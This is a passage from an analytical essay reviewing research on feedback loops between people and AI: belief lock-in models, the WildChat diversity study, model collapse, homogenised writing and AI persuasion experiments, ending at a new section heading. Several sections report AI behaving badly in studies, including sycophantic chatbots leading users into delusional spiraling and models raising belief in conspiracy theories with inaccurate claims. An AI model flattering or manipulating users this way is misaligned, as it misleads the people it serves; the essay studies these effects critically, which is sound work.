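Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, proposed making the study of this kind of cycle a separate field. They focus mostly on recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media, but one of their examples is a policing simulation by Ensign and colleagues. In the simulation, a system sends officers each day to the districts where it predicts the most crime. The officers find crime there partly because they are patrolling there, and their reports raise the next day's prediction. The simulated crime figures drifted away from the historical ones. Ensign and colleagues described the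 process with simple urn models related to the Pólya urn, and corrected it by making further patrols in a district less likely as reports from it came in.

Beliefs might seem safer than patrols. People have evidence of their own, and one would expect it to correct them sooner or later.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) aim to show when people's own evidence fails to correct them. They hypothesize that the feedback loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that are then hard to shift with opposing evidence.

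Their formal model consists of one AI and N − 1 people. All of them estimate the same unknown number, such as the share of patients whom a drug helps. At every step, each person takes a noisy measurement and averages it with all their earlier ones to get a private estimate. The person's confidence in this estimate, defined as its precision (the reciprocal of the variance), grows by the same amount with each measurement. The people never talk to each other. Each person reports an overall belief to the AI, the AI pools these beliefs and announces the result, and each person combines that result with their private estimate to form a new overall belief.

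They combine the two using Bayes' theorem for independent sources, averaging the estimates weighted by confidence and adding the confidences. They first discount what they hear according to how much they trust its source. The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. A trust of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it. Suppose a woman's private estimate is 4, with a confidence of 10, and the AI announces 6, with a confidence of 100. If her trust in the AI is 0.1, she counts its confidence as 10, the same as her own, so she moves to 5 and her confidence rises to 20.

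A user is right to add the AI's confidence to her own if its answer rests on evidence she has not already counted. At first it mostly does, because the answer contains other people's measurements. But her new belief then goes back to the AI, which pools it with everyone else's. All of these beliefs already contain the AI's last answer, yet when the AI reports the pooled result, she treats it as independent confirmation. She and the other users therefore count the same measurements again in every later round.

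Whether this matters depends on how much returns. One unit of a person's confidence enters the pool as λ₁ units, and each of the N − 1 people then takes in λ₁λ₂ units of it. The whole population has therefore got back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. Qiu and colleagues prove that everything turns on whether this number exceeds 1. At

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

each round trip returns exactly what went in. Below that, the echoes of any measurement die away and everyone's belief converges on the truth. Above it, the echoes grow, and the chance that beliefs converge on the truth is zero.

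The threshold is easy to reach. With 100 people and one AI (N = 101), trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough. A round trip between the people and the AI takes two steps, so recycled confidence is multiplied at each step by the square root of the threshold number.

| Trust each way (N = 101) | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Recycled confidence after 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.01 times | 0.0001 times |
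| 0.10 | 1.00 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | 38 times | 1,470 times |

Private evidence grows in proportion to time, so it only doubles between step 20 and step 40. With trust of 0.12, the confidence already in the loop grows 38-fold over the same period. New measurements are as good as the old ones, but they count for less and less.

In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, beliefs reached the truth when the threshold number was 0.9. At 1, beliefs still tended towards the truth, but people became overconfident. At 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a wrong value.

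### What the theorem establishes

The printed theorem seems to use the symbol for people's private estimates, μ̂, instead of the one for their overall beliefs, ν̂. With μ̂, the theorem would be that private estimates fail to converge on the truth. This can't be right, because a private estimate is an average of independent measurements, which converges on the truth whatever the AI does. The proof in the appendix is about overall beliefs, and the theorem makes sense with ν̂.

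A larger reservation is that "false" here means only that the group doesn't converge on exactly the right number. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error. With trust of 0.12 in the example above, the equations imply that about 84 per cent of the weight in everyone's final belief comes from the first ten steps, and 97 per cent from the first twenty. The group in effect stops learning early, but by then a hundred people have taken ten or twenty measurements each, so its final error will typically be less than a twentieth of the error in a single measurement. Someone working alone would need several hundred measurements to do as well. Higher trust makes the error larger, because beliefs settle sooner.

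The loop does far more damage if everyone's early evidence was wrong in the same way, or if the world changes. Suppose the drug becomes less effective after step 20 because the disease has evolved. However long people kept observing the drug, their beliefs would adjust by less than 3 per cent of the change. Early evidence counts for most, as early draws did in the Pólya urn, but here people have good new evidence and barely use it.

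Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their model it lasts only while trust stays high. Even in an appendix extension where trust varies over time, lock-in requires the threshold number to remain above 1. If trust in the example fell from 0.12 to 0.08 after 40 steps, recycled confidence would shrink by a fifth at every step, undoing the 1,470-fold growth in about 33 steps. People's beliefs would then depend mainly on their own evidence again. Whether lock-in lasts therefore depends largely on whether anything would make people trust the AI less.

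The more users there are, the less trust is needed to reach the threshold. With 100 million users, trust of only 0.0001 each way would be enough. Qiu and colleagues warn in a footnote against concluding that lock-in is almost certain for a popular chatbot, because people may trust each source less as a group grows. They suggest that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

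I think the more basic question is how much confidence the AI expresses. In the model, the AI adds up its users' confidence, so one with a million users is far more confident than one with a hundred. If it instead reported the confidence of its average user, the number of users would cancel out, and recycled confidence could grow only if people trusted the AI more than they trusted themselves.

Developers could also give each person a separate assistant that learns from that person alone. Qiu and colleagues argue that this only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. By their formula, however, a loop of one person and one AI passes the threshold only if λ₁λ₂ is above 1, so at least one of the two must trust the other more than itself. Sycophancy is another risk for such a pair. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) shows in a formal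 model that a chatbot inclined to agree with its user can mislead even a perfectly rational user.

Real AI systems also learn from sources other than their users, including other documents and problems with checkable answers. Qiu and colleagues list this among the forces that could prevent lock-in. In their equations, however, the AI already makes its own measurement at every step, and lock-in still occurs above the threshold. This is because the measurements add evidence at a steady rate, while the evidence from the feedback loop compounds. Outside sources would help more if they made the AI give less weight to what users tell it, which would lower λ₁.

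### The simulation

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions on a topic. The same model also played an authority that these simulated people consulted and that got its views from them. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. They included whether population decline is good for the young, and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring earlier. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

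On all four topics, variety fell and the group ended near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, the agents began in two opposed camps with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern in eight runs.

This result supports the formal model less than it might seem to. Pooling and averaging would leave two balanced camps somewhere near the middle, so something else must have pushed the agents to an extreme, possibly their instructions. The instructions described the authority as having expertise and each agent as keen to update its view. They also required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and did not allow agents to answer that the issue is complex. The authority had to choose one of the existing beliefs, which by itself tends to remove variety.

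The simulated people also shared a single underlying model and received no new evidence, whereas the formal model describes people who keep receiving evidence but stop responding to it. Qiu and colleagues say they want to add new evidence in later simulations. For now, the simulation mainly shows that agents told to defer to a source that repeats their own views will come to agree.

### The WildChat study

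Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models on a site that offered access to them. It covers about a year, with a four-month gap in the GPT-4 data. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated and extracted more than five million concepts from the full collection. They then used a language model to select the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden.

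They arranged the concepts in a tree, with broad subjects near the top and specific ones at the ends of the branches. Their main measure of diversity is based on the smallest branch that contains two concepts drawn at random from what users wrote. Diversity is close to 1 if that branch is usually the whole tree, and 0 if every concept is the same.

Qiu and colleagues first asked whether diversity fell over time. Diversity on value-laden subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. The direction of the GPT-3.5 trend also depended on the measure and on which messages they included. They suggest that people may have divided their tasks between the two models, but concede that this wouldn't explain the difference on value-laden subjects.

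They also checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, it did at all three switches they could test, though for the last GPT-3.5 version the result was not significant on most of the other measures. This is better evidence than a simple trend, because most other influences on users change gradually and wouldn't bend the trend on a particular day.

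A new version might still attract different users, or old users might bring it different tasks. To check, Qiu and colleagues compared each of the most active 1 per cent of users before and after the switches. All six of their estimates pointed to lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The estimate for the main measure, based on 181 users, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

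Even a firm result here would not show whether people had come to agree more, because the tree records what they wrote about but not which side they took. Someone who defends the death penalty and someone who attacks it both contribute the concept "death penalty". A population could therefore write about fewer subjects without agreeing any more than before, or come to agree on everything while writing about as many as before.

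The other gap is the lack of evidence for the loop itself. A new version may differ from the old one in skill, style and willingness to discuss politics, and any of these could change what people type. Attributing a change to the feedback loop would require evidence that the new version had learned from users whom the old version had influenced. Pedreschi and colleagues had already explained that a proper study would need to know, for each round of a loop, what the system recommended, how people reacted, and how its owners retrained it on those reactions. WildChat contains the first two but not the retraining data.

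Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occur. They suggest that AI companies, which hold the data, could run randomised trials, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some people but not others. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the WildChat analysis.

### Later models of the loop

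Several groups have since modelled similar loops, and comparing their different assumptions shows which conclusions depend on the details. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) start from a standard model in which people repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. They add an AI that trains on everyone's beliefs and reports a weighted average back. Each person gets only one piece of private evidence, at the start. The ideal outcome is a consensus that gives each person's evidence equal weight.

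Acemoglu and colleagues model a population with a majority and a minority who mostly listen to their own group. The majority's views therefore get too much weight even without AI. An AI could correct for this if its training gave the minority's views more weight, but its designers don't know exactly how segregated the two groups are or how much each relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether some range of training weights would improve on having no AI across all the plausible cases. They find that such a range exists if the AI updates slowly enough, but that there is essentially none if it updates too fast, because the AI then keeps training on beliefs it has just shaped.

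Weighting the training data heavily towards the majority always increases the error. If the majority makes up two thirds of the population, for example, giving it more than 80 per cent of the weight is certain to have this effect. Weighting the data towards the minority helps only when segregation is moderate, at least if people rely on the AI fairly little. Separate AI systems, each trained on data from the group with first-hand knowledge of a subject, improve learning compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one subject.

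In this model, people would reach a permanent consensus even without AI, because no evidence arrives after the start. The AI changes which consensus they reach and how far it is from the ideal. We can therefore use the model to study whether an AI-mediated society would settle on worse beliefs, but not whether AI makes settling more likely.

A feedback loop can also run through people's conversations, without any retraining of the AI. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who pass messages to each other through an AI that slightly alters them. It finds that, under some conditions, average opinion moves further than the AI shifts any one message. Suppose that everyone gives 20 per cent weight to their original view and 80 per cent to what they hear, and that the AI shifts every message one point to the left. Average opinion then settles four points to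 the left, because people repeat what they have heard and the AI shifts it again. It moves no further, and would return to its starting point if the AI's bias went away.

### Model collapse and knowledge collapse

Some feedback loops involve no people. When models train on more and more text that they or other models have produced, their output tends to converge and may get worse. "Model collapse" usually refers to this process, though *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) notes that researchers use the term for a broad range of effects. The paper itself focuses on the loss of rare forms of language.

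Rare forms disappear through sampling. If a model uses a phrase once in every 2,100 texts, a pool of 2,100 new texts has about a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. A model trained from scratch on that pool would never learn the phrase, and later rounds would not bring it back. This differs from the Pólya urn, in which no colour ever dies out.

*Break Step* (2026) repeatedly trained eight small open models on their own output, keeping 2,100 texts per round. Some lost variety of vocabulary much faster than others, even though the procedure was the same. Each round started from a fresh copy of the original model, so only the text carried changes from one round to the next.

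"Knowledge collapse" is a similar narrowing in what models, or the people who use them, know. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found that a group of different models holds up better than a single one when they train on their shared output. For one small model family, the best degree of diversity kept rising with more rounds of training, up to 20. A few competing AI systems might therefore preserve variety for a while, but not for very long.

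In practice, people are the main source of fresh text, like the balls that arrive from outside in the modified urn. Acemoglu and colleagues connect the two kinds of loop on this point. If people take more of their views from models, their writing contains less independent information, even if they type every word themselves.

### From facts to values

The lock-in model concerns a question with a true answer. Many moral and political questions may not have one, but part of the model's mechanism could still apply to them. If people form their values partly from experience and partly from an AI that pools everyone's values, they could count the same values twice and give later experience less and less weight. The society would then have fixed the attitudes of whichever generation came first, though without locking anyone into a falsehood.

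Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, model values directly in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Each person has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of that person's values and pulls the person towards it. Because the estimate is an average over the past, the assistant slows people in adapting their values when circumstances change. As the target for this adaptation, they assume that each set of circumstances has an "optimal" set of values, meaning those that serve people best in it. They say they intend no ethical claim by this.

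For one person and one assistant in a steadily changing world, they derive how far the person's values trail behind the optimum:

lag = (a + m) / (m × w)

Here a is the strength of the assistant's pull, m is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the person, and w is how fast the person learns from circumstances. With no pull and the default learning speed of 0.05, people lag 20 steps behind. With the default pull and updating speed, both 0.1, they lag 40 steps behind. Raising the pull to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps. If the assistant kept its picture completely up to date (m = 1), the default pull would add only two steps.

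A society that adapts to changing circumstances 40 or 120 steps late is still adapting, although Tomašev and colleagues describe their results as a risk of value lock-in. With the default settings, their equations imply that a population with strongly pulling assistants recovers slowly from a sudden shock, whereas they report that it "gets trapped" far from the new optimum. People with no assistant close half the gap in about 14 steps, and those with the strong pull take about 80. The simulation stopped 120 steps after the shock, when more than a third of the gap would have remained for the second group, so their slow recovery could easily be mistaken for no recovery, much like slow change in Tocqueville's stationary society.

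The two newer models seem to have opposite implications for how quickly to retrain an AI. Tomašev and colleagues find that faster updating reduces the harm, while Acemoglu and colleagues find that it increases it. The results differ because one AI tracks a single person and the other tracks a whole population. A personal assistant that updates slowly keeps reflecting its user's past views back to them, while a global system that updates fast absorbs the population's latest beliefs before independent evidence can correct them. A company that retrains a single model for everyone and also lets it remember each user has both problems, and the best updating speed for one may be wrong for the other.

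In the lock-in model, recovery depends on people trusting the AI less once it has misled them. The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggest that this happens only if people learn that the AI was wrong. Participants trusted language models highly from the start, even if they had never used one, and relied on them less only after learning of their errors. Even when the experimenters told participants that the model had argued for a false position four rounds in a row, reliance fell to around chance level only among those who had already been very confident of their own answers.

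Outside a laboratory, people sometimes get such feedback about facts, for instance when a recommended medicine doesn't work. It is much less clear how they would find out that an AI had given them bad values. If people lose trust only when they discover errors, λ₂ could stay high for moral questions long after it had dropped for factual ones.

Some evidence counts against the claim that beliefs acquired from AI are hard to change. Across the four experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models could raise or lower belief in the theory, but later corrections reversed the increase. However, participants had held their new belief only briefly, and the correction came from researchers who knew the truth. In the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe,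 people would have held the belief for years and would be seeking corrections from a system that had learned it from them.

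## Whether AI makes opinions and expression more alike

If millions of people take information and wording from the same few AI models, they might start to sound alike, and eventually to think alike. Researchers call a fall in the variety of opinions, ideas or expression across a population "homogenisation". They have looked for it in models' answers, in the text people write with AI, and in what people believe afterwards. It can occur in one of these without occurring in the others. Models might all give similar answers while their users go on disagreeing, and a person can accept a model's wording without adopting its views.

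### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They took the requests from WildChat, the collection of real conversations that Qiu and colleagues also used. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. The similarity score for two texts is close to 1 if they mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

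In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe some iPhone cases, models from two different companies, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the effect by asking models for a metaphor about time. When they plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models, they saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and used a language model to record what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent and the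 weaver in 13.6 per cent. In a set of answers that Jiang's team shared with them, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. So the answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones.

That corrects the description, but the answers still look much alike. In about 81 per cent of random pairs from the shared set, both answers would mention the river. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it makes answers look more alike than most of the other topics would.

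Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues use randomly paired answers to different requests as a reference. Those pairs have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two descriptions of an iPhone case will share a subject, a format and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs still scored above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang's study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains to be explained. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline.

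Neither team collected answers from people. Most people might also compare time to a river if asked for a metaphor, in which case the models are only repeating a cliché. Showing that AI narrows human expression requires knowing how varied people's expression is without it.

A general reason to expect some narrowing is that large models work best in situations that were common in their training data and worst in rare or new ones, as Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare the possible result to the deadening uniformity that the sociologist Max Weber feared from bureaucracy, but they also think designers could build systems in which models with different perspectives debate each other. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt made answers measurably more varied, so at least part of the sameness is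 a default that users can change.

### Similar writing

People rarely send a model identical requests, and they can edit the answers, so their writing might stay varied even if models' answers don't. Schaeffer and colleagues cite several earlier works that took the risk to human expression seriously, including Doshi and Hauser (2024). Later experiments have measured this risk by comparing people who write with and without AI.

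In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants wrote alone, while others saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same subject was 0.48 without the suggestions and 0.54 with them. Indian writing moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the reverse.

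The rise is modest, given that GPT-4o supplied about half of the text in the Indians' essays and over 40 per cent in the Americans'. It is also less certain than the published statistics suggest, because Agarwal and colleagues treated 6,960 pairs of texts as separate observations even though every text appeared in at least 24 pairs. With only 118 people, a few unusual writers could affect many of the comparisons.

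A different test gave a similar result. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell whether an Indian or an American had written a text. It was right 90.6 per cent of the time for texts written without AI and 83.5 per cent for texts written with it. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. The emails didn't mention biryani or Thanksgiving, so the AI must have changed something subtler than the choice of subject.

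The topics people chose changed less clearly. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas as the first festival, but about the same share of Indians wrote about Christmas without AI (3 in 24) as with it (5 in 36). Sushi, which no Indian chose without AI, appeared in three essays written with it. Indians who wrote about Diwali with AI tended to mention sweets and family gatherings and leave out the worship rituals that others described. The AI also increased the variety of words within each Indian essay, which shows that an essay's vocabulary can become more varied even as the essay becomes more similar to others.

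Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, ran a much larger experiment on political writing. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version of each paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. Without knowing which version was which, more than 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, such as how confident or educated the writer seemed.

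Readers' ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied less on 22 of the 29 attributes. AI mostly helped writers who had scored low. Writers who seemed unconfident in their own paragraphs gained about 18 points on a 100-point scale, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. But AI also made writers seem more extreme, by 4.5 points on average. Writing can therefore become more alike in tone while the opinions in it seem further apart.

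Someone who reads many AI-assisted paragraphs will think the public is surer of its opinions than it is, because AI has removed the writers' hesitation from the text. The effect resembles preference falsification, except that the writers were under no social pressure. They approved the paragraphs themselves and edited only 23 per cent of them. Tocqueville's silent dissenters would find it even harder to recognise each other if AI had removed the doubt from everything they read.

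Which of the three models people used made little difference. All three changed readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure, and no two had significant effects in opposite directions on any measure. Impressions changed less when the writer contributed more. The average change was 10.5 points when the model received only a number for the writer's position, and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph.

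Warnings about the changes did not make writers edit more or prefer their own text. Röttger and colleagues reduced the added extremeness by using a trained reward model to choose among several drafts, but writers then accepted the AI's text less often. A company that wanted to preserve its users' positions might have to offer them text they liked less.

### Shifts in opinion

Using a model's sentences might also affect what a person thinks. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes one way this could happen. Writers who see AI suggestions spend less effort searching their memories for ideas and more on judging and developing what the AI offers. As a result, they might not think of views that the AI never suggests.

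Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether an AI writing assistant can change what people think as well as what they write. They asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant configured to favour one answer. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph supporting that answer, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

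Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of them from the same team, published two further experiments in March 2026, described in Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those with autocomplete suggestions that favoured testing ended nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. A plain list of the AI's arguments had less effect, so writing alongside the suggestions seems to add to their influence.

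The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could see that individuals had moved towards the AI's position while the control group had not. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced. Telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

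Warnings can work in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced how much of an AI system's bias people adopted when classifying tissue samples. It may have helped because people could check the AI's advice against the sample, which they can't do with an essay on the death penalty.

The researchers in these autocomplete experiments deliberately biased the suggestions. Their results show how a slanted assistant can affect the person using it, but not how slanted ordinary assistants are. The researchers also measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the experiments don't show whether the new opinions lasted.

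### Persuasion and how quickly it fades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about duration. In four experiments, AI systems or humans tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

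AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win a £1,000 prize. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for human persuaders, depending on the group.

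Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

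These findings make it hard to argue that AI use must stabilise opinion. Tocqueville thought an innovator in a democracy would struggle to win people over one at a time, but AI can apparently do this better than elite debaters can. People campaigning against a long-settled view could use AI just as well as the view's defenders.

The effects mostly faded, however. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment on charity, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

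An influence that fades this much after a single conversation can't fix opinions in place by itself. Daily use of AI might renew the effect before it wears off, but a one-conversation experiment can't show whether repeated conversations add up. If they did, opinions would depend on the AI continuing to push the same way, and might drift back once it stopped.

Hackenburg and colleagues also consider who would gain from persuasive AI. It could help small charities compete with rich rivals, or give the rich another advantage. If both sides of a dispute had equally good systems, influence could pass to the companies that build them, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. This is one way persuasive AI could protect existing opinion, since supporters of a view that no leading model would defend would have to rely on slower human persuaders while their opponents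 used AI.

### When a shift makes people more alike

People's opinions can shift without becoming more alike. If everyone moves half a point to the left, they disagree as much as before. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that large numbers of people using one biased model could sway a whole population. That would change the average opinion, but opinions would become more alike only if people far from the model's position moved more than people near it.

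Suppose opinions on a question run from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. The table compares a population that uses a single AI system, whose answers favour 80, with one randomly divided between two systems, whose answers favour 20 and 80. The calculations leave out the limits at the ends of the scale.

| How far each person moves | Standard deviation with one AI | Standard deviation with two opposed AIs |
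|---|---|---|
| No movement | 25 | 25 |
| 10 points in the AI's direction | 25 | 26.9 |
| A tenth of the way to the AI's position | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| Half of the way to the AI's position | 12.5 | 19.5 |

If AI shifts everyone's opinions by the same amount, a single system leaves the variety of opinion unchanged, while two opposed systems make the population more divided. If AI instead draws people towards a particular position, even two opposed systems make opinions more alike, because each pulls in people from the opposite end of the range. Competition between models therefore protects variety less than one might expect, though it matters more when the pull is strong. The result would be different if people chose the system that already agreed with them.

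Some evidence supports the second pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out relatively opposed to the position and 3.7 points among those who started out relatively favourable. They caution that people who already agree with a position have less room to move further towards it.

Competing models would also need different leanings. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) notes that the effect on opinion could depend on which tools people choose. The agreement among the three models in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that having several companies doesn't by itself make models differ much, at least in how they present an opinion.

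### AI as a referee

AI can tell people who is right, as well as shape how they express their views. Hackenburg and colleagues note that users now bring AI systems into public political debates. If both sides accepted the AI's answer, an argument that might have lasted for years could end in seconds.

People may reject an AI's answer, even an accurate one, because it conflicts with what they already believe, and their opinions then do not converge on it. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* studies how adults respond when an automated fact-checker corrects misinformation they have seen before, and reports limits on how well such corrections work.

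AI can also write a compromise. The "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, takes a group's written opinions and drafts a statement that all the members might support. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) discusses this system as part of a wider effort to use language models in democratic deliberation, where the models could summarise what people say and aggregate their opinions.

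People can support a joint statement without changing their minds. Those who want very different tax rates can all endorse a statement that taxes should be fair. Janet Connor, of Leiden University, makes a related criticism of Polis, an online platform for finding agreement in large groups. She argues that its developers treat consensus as a pattern for a computer to find, when it used to be something people achieved by talking. In her view, the platform creates "illusions of consensus".

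An apparent consensus could still discourage people from reopening a question. Readers of the statement may assume that the dispute is over, and those who disagree may assume they are alone. But the same tool could have the opposite effect if it also reported minority views, since dissenters would then learn that others share their view.

How much AI makes opinions alike depends largely on which views it presents as agreed. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* observes that training, fine-tuning and the wording of a question all affect which views a chatbot's answer treats as "consensus" and which it dismisses. Human mediators have biases too, but two groups with different mediators would at least get different biases.

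### Whether chatbots lead people to expert opinion

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks chatbots make opinions more alike, and that this is largely good. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him calling language models "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts. He thinks social media had shifted power towards ordinary people's beliefs and biases. According to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*, he builds on Dylan Matthews's description of language models as an "epistemically converging" technology, meaning that they bring people's pictures of reality closer together.

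Williams bases his argument on how social media and chatbots work. Social media rewarded division and negativity, and it let people who distrusted the establishment find each other. Hvylya's *Anti-social media* reports Williams's view that this helped populists more than fake news did, because voters encountered many opinions that elites had kept out of public discussion. By contrast, companies build chatbots to give accurate and balanced answers that agree with experts, and each user talks to the chatbot alone.

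Some data fit Williams's argument. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people who used chatbots learned about as much as people who searched the internet themselves, so fears that chatbots would leave users misinformed about politics look exaggerated. But the chatbots were also no better than search at bringing people closer to the facts. Williams compares chatbots with social media, and testing that comparison would require people to replace some of their time on social media with a chatbot.

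Other evidence suggests that the pull towards expert opinion comes from developers' decisions and could disappear. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* found in experiments that language models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy differed widely between models, and that people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. If a government or company had its chatbot lead users away from expert opinion, many users would probably not notice.

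Even if Williams is right, agreement with experts isn't lock-in, because experts change their minds. If doctors found that a common drug was harmful, people who followed medical opinion through chatbots might well change their views sooner than people who followed their friends. Opinion would be uniform but would still respond to evidence. This depends on experts continuing to do their own research, since experts who relied on the same models as everyone else could become part of the feedback loop too.

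The argument also applies much better to facts than to values. An economist can estimate how a higher minimum wage would affect employment, but has no special authority on how much inequality a country should accept. There is no expert consensus on that question for a chatbot to pass on, so a moderate answer might instead reflect the most common view in its training data, or the one its developers thought least likely to offend.

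### From similar wording to fixed values

Similar wording would lead to fixed values only if several other conditions held. One is that people's private opinions follow what they write. The autocomplete experiments are evidence that this happens over a short period when the assistant is biased, but many people who write with AI are drafting emails or job applications that express no opinion.

Opinions across the whole population would then have to become less varied. To show this, researchers would need to measure the same population's opinions for years, ideally alongside those of a similar population that used AI less. They would also need to record which side people took, which the WildChat study did not do.

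The change would also have to reach values, and a person can change her mind about fracking without changing her values. Agarwal and colleagues came close to testing this directly. After the writing tasks, they gave participants a short survey of ten basic values, including tradition, power and conformity, and used it to confirm that Indians and Americans differed on eight of them. Comparing participants who had written with AI to those who hadn't, within each country, would show whether the suggestions had affected these values. Writing four short texts would probably have no effect, but researchers could use the same design to study people who had used AI for several years.

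Finally, people would have to become less willing to change their values later. This step distinguishes lock-in from fashion, and it has the least evidence behind it. People who all think alike can still change together, as Mill said of European dress. The evidence on persuasion so far points the other way, since AI can shift opinions substantially but most of the shift wears off. To test for growing resistance, researchers could give the same new argument to heavy and light AI users who start with the same opinion, and see whether the heavy users change their opinions less.

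## AI assistants that keep people in the views they already hold

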